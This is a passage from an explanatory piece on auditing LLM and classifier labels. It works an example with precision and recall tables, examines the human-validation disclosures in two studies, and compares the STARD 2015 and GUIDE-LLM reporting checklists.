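The second raters and the specialist agree that neither of the two supposed threats among the unflagged posts is a threat. The second raters also find no threats among the 63 "harmless" posts, but by the rule of three this only shows that the first raters were wrong about fewer than roughly 5% of such posts. The 39 unclear posts stay unclear, but the specialist gives a best judgement on each.

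| Group | Clear threat | Clearly harmless | Unclear, probably a threat | Unclear, probably harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged | 42 | 30 | 7 | 21 |
| 300 unflagged | 0 | 289 | 1 | 10 |

With the weights applied, the auditor can publish these results.

| Measure | All posts, using best judgements | 95% interval | Clear posts only | Range if unclear posts could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
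| Precision | 49% | 39–59% | 58% | 42–70% |
| Recall | 94% | 73–99% | 100% | 54–100% |
| Share of threats | 4.8% | 3.9–6.5% | 4.1% | 3.9–9.8% |

The true values, 48.6%, 90% and 5%, are all within the intervals in the third column. But the recall estimate depends on a single missed threat, and a second one would have lowered it to 88%. The second opinions were worth getting, because without them the two false threats among the unflagged posts would have counted as 605 missed threats and reduced the estimate to 83%.

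### What two papers disclosed

Zeng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether flagged messages were mistreatment. One of the researchers then relabelled 107 items blind and agreed with Claude on 83% to 100% of them, depending on the task. They disclose that these items were the first rows of each sample, not a random draw, so the agreement rates may not represent the full samples.

The rows for messages flagged by the list of text patterns were sorted by category, so the first 55, which the researcher checked, were all about profanity. Nobody checked Claude's judgement on attempts to override the chatbot's rules or on sexual coercion, the two largest categories in the adjusted estimates. A random 55 of the 551 labels would have included seven or eight of each. The first rows of another sample were also unusual, with 22.7% positive compared with 8.1% in the whole sample. Readers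 can tell how little the human check covers only because Zeng and colleagues described how they chose the items.

*Jawboning the Fed* gives many useful details about its raters. They were three economics students who worked at most two hours a day, and each received the articles in a different random order. The researchers told them there was no time pressure, to discourage them from using AI.

The paper is less clear about how many of the 250 sampled articles the researchers analysed. According to the appendix, 224 had complete ratings, and the researchers dropped ten of those because the three raters chose three different labels. According to a note to the results, all 250 had complete human ratings, and the researchers dropped ten. Leaving out 36 articles instead of ten would widen the possible range of agreement on the full sample from 4 points to more than 14.

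Fortunately, the paper also includes the full table of counts.

| Human majority | LLMs: dovish | LLMs: hawkish | LLMs: not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 77 | 1 | 2 |
| Hawkish | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Not relevant | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| **Total** | 97 | 73 | 70 |

The counts add up to 240, and the column totals are just below the 100, 75 and 75 articles that the researchers drew. The main agreement figure, 78.8% (81% after weighting), therefore comes from 240 articles, not 214.

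The table also shows that the LLMs' precision was 79% for dovish articles but only 64% for hawkish ones, a difference that overall agreement hides. The researchers argue that false alarms would, if anything, have weakened the effects they measured, which is reassuring for their finding that dovish pressure moves markets. But they found no detectable effect of hawkish pressure, and labelling errors could be part of the reason, since about a third of the hawkish labels were wrong.

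### What to report

The STARD medical checklist dates from 2003. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes how 85 experts revised it into STARD 2015, which has 30 items. STARD-AI, a version for AI, followed in 2025.

In July 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published a 14-item checklist for LLMs in the behavioural and social sciences in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They kept only items that more than two-thirds of an 80-member panel voted to include. The full form, *GUIDE-LLM*, has one item on human validation, with detailed instructions.

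The table lists what readers need to know about an audit and where each checklist covers it.

| What to report | STARD 2015 | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and exact prompt | Item 10a, as part of describing the test | Items B.1 to B.4, C.1 and C.2 |
| Changes to the prompt, and whether reviewers' feedback led to them | Not covered | Items C.1 and E.1 |
| How the auditor chose the items | Item 9 | Item E.1 |
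| Who the raters were and how they were trained | Only as part of item 10b | Item E.1 |
| Whether raters could see the classifier's output | Item 13b | Item E.1 covers independence, but not blinding explicitly |
| How the auditor settled disagreements | Only as part of item 10b | Item E.1 |
| The rule for unclear or missing labels | Items 15 and 16 | Not covered for human labels |
| The reason for the sample size | Item 18 | Not covered |
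| Counts at every step, from items drawn to items analysed | Item 19, as a diagram | Not covered |
| The raw table of human and classifier labels | Item 23 | Not covered |
| Confidence intervals | Item 24 | Not covered |
| Sampling weights, with separate counts for each sampling group | Not covered explicitly | Not covered explicitly |

GUIDE-LLM covers prompts and raters better than STARD, which was written for medical tests, but STARD is better on the numbers readers need to recalculate a result. Neither checklist explicitly requires sampling weights, which readers of a balanced audit also need.

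TRIPOD-LLM, a medical checklist for LLMs reproduced in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026), has researchers describe their training, tuning and evaluation data separately.

A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting. More than 200 journals had adopted the STARD checklist by 2016, but Korevaar and colleagues describe the improvement in reporting as modest. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* examined 114 radiology studies from 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results or chose their sample size, and fewer than 20% published the raw table.

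Some of this information can't be recovered later. Zeng and colleagues, for example, didn't keep the exact prompt they gave Claude or its reasons for each label, so others can check its judgements only by labelling the messages again. *How to use GUIDE-LLM* recommends filling in the checklist during the study instead of at the end.
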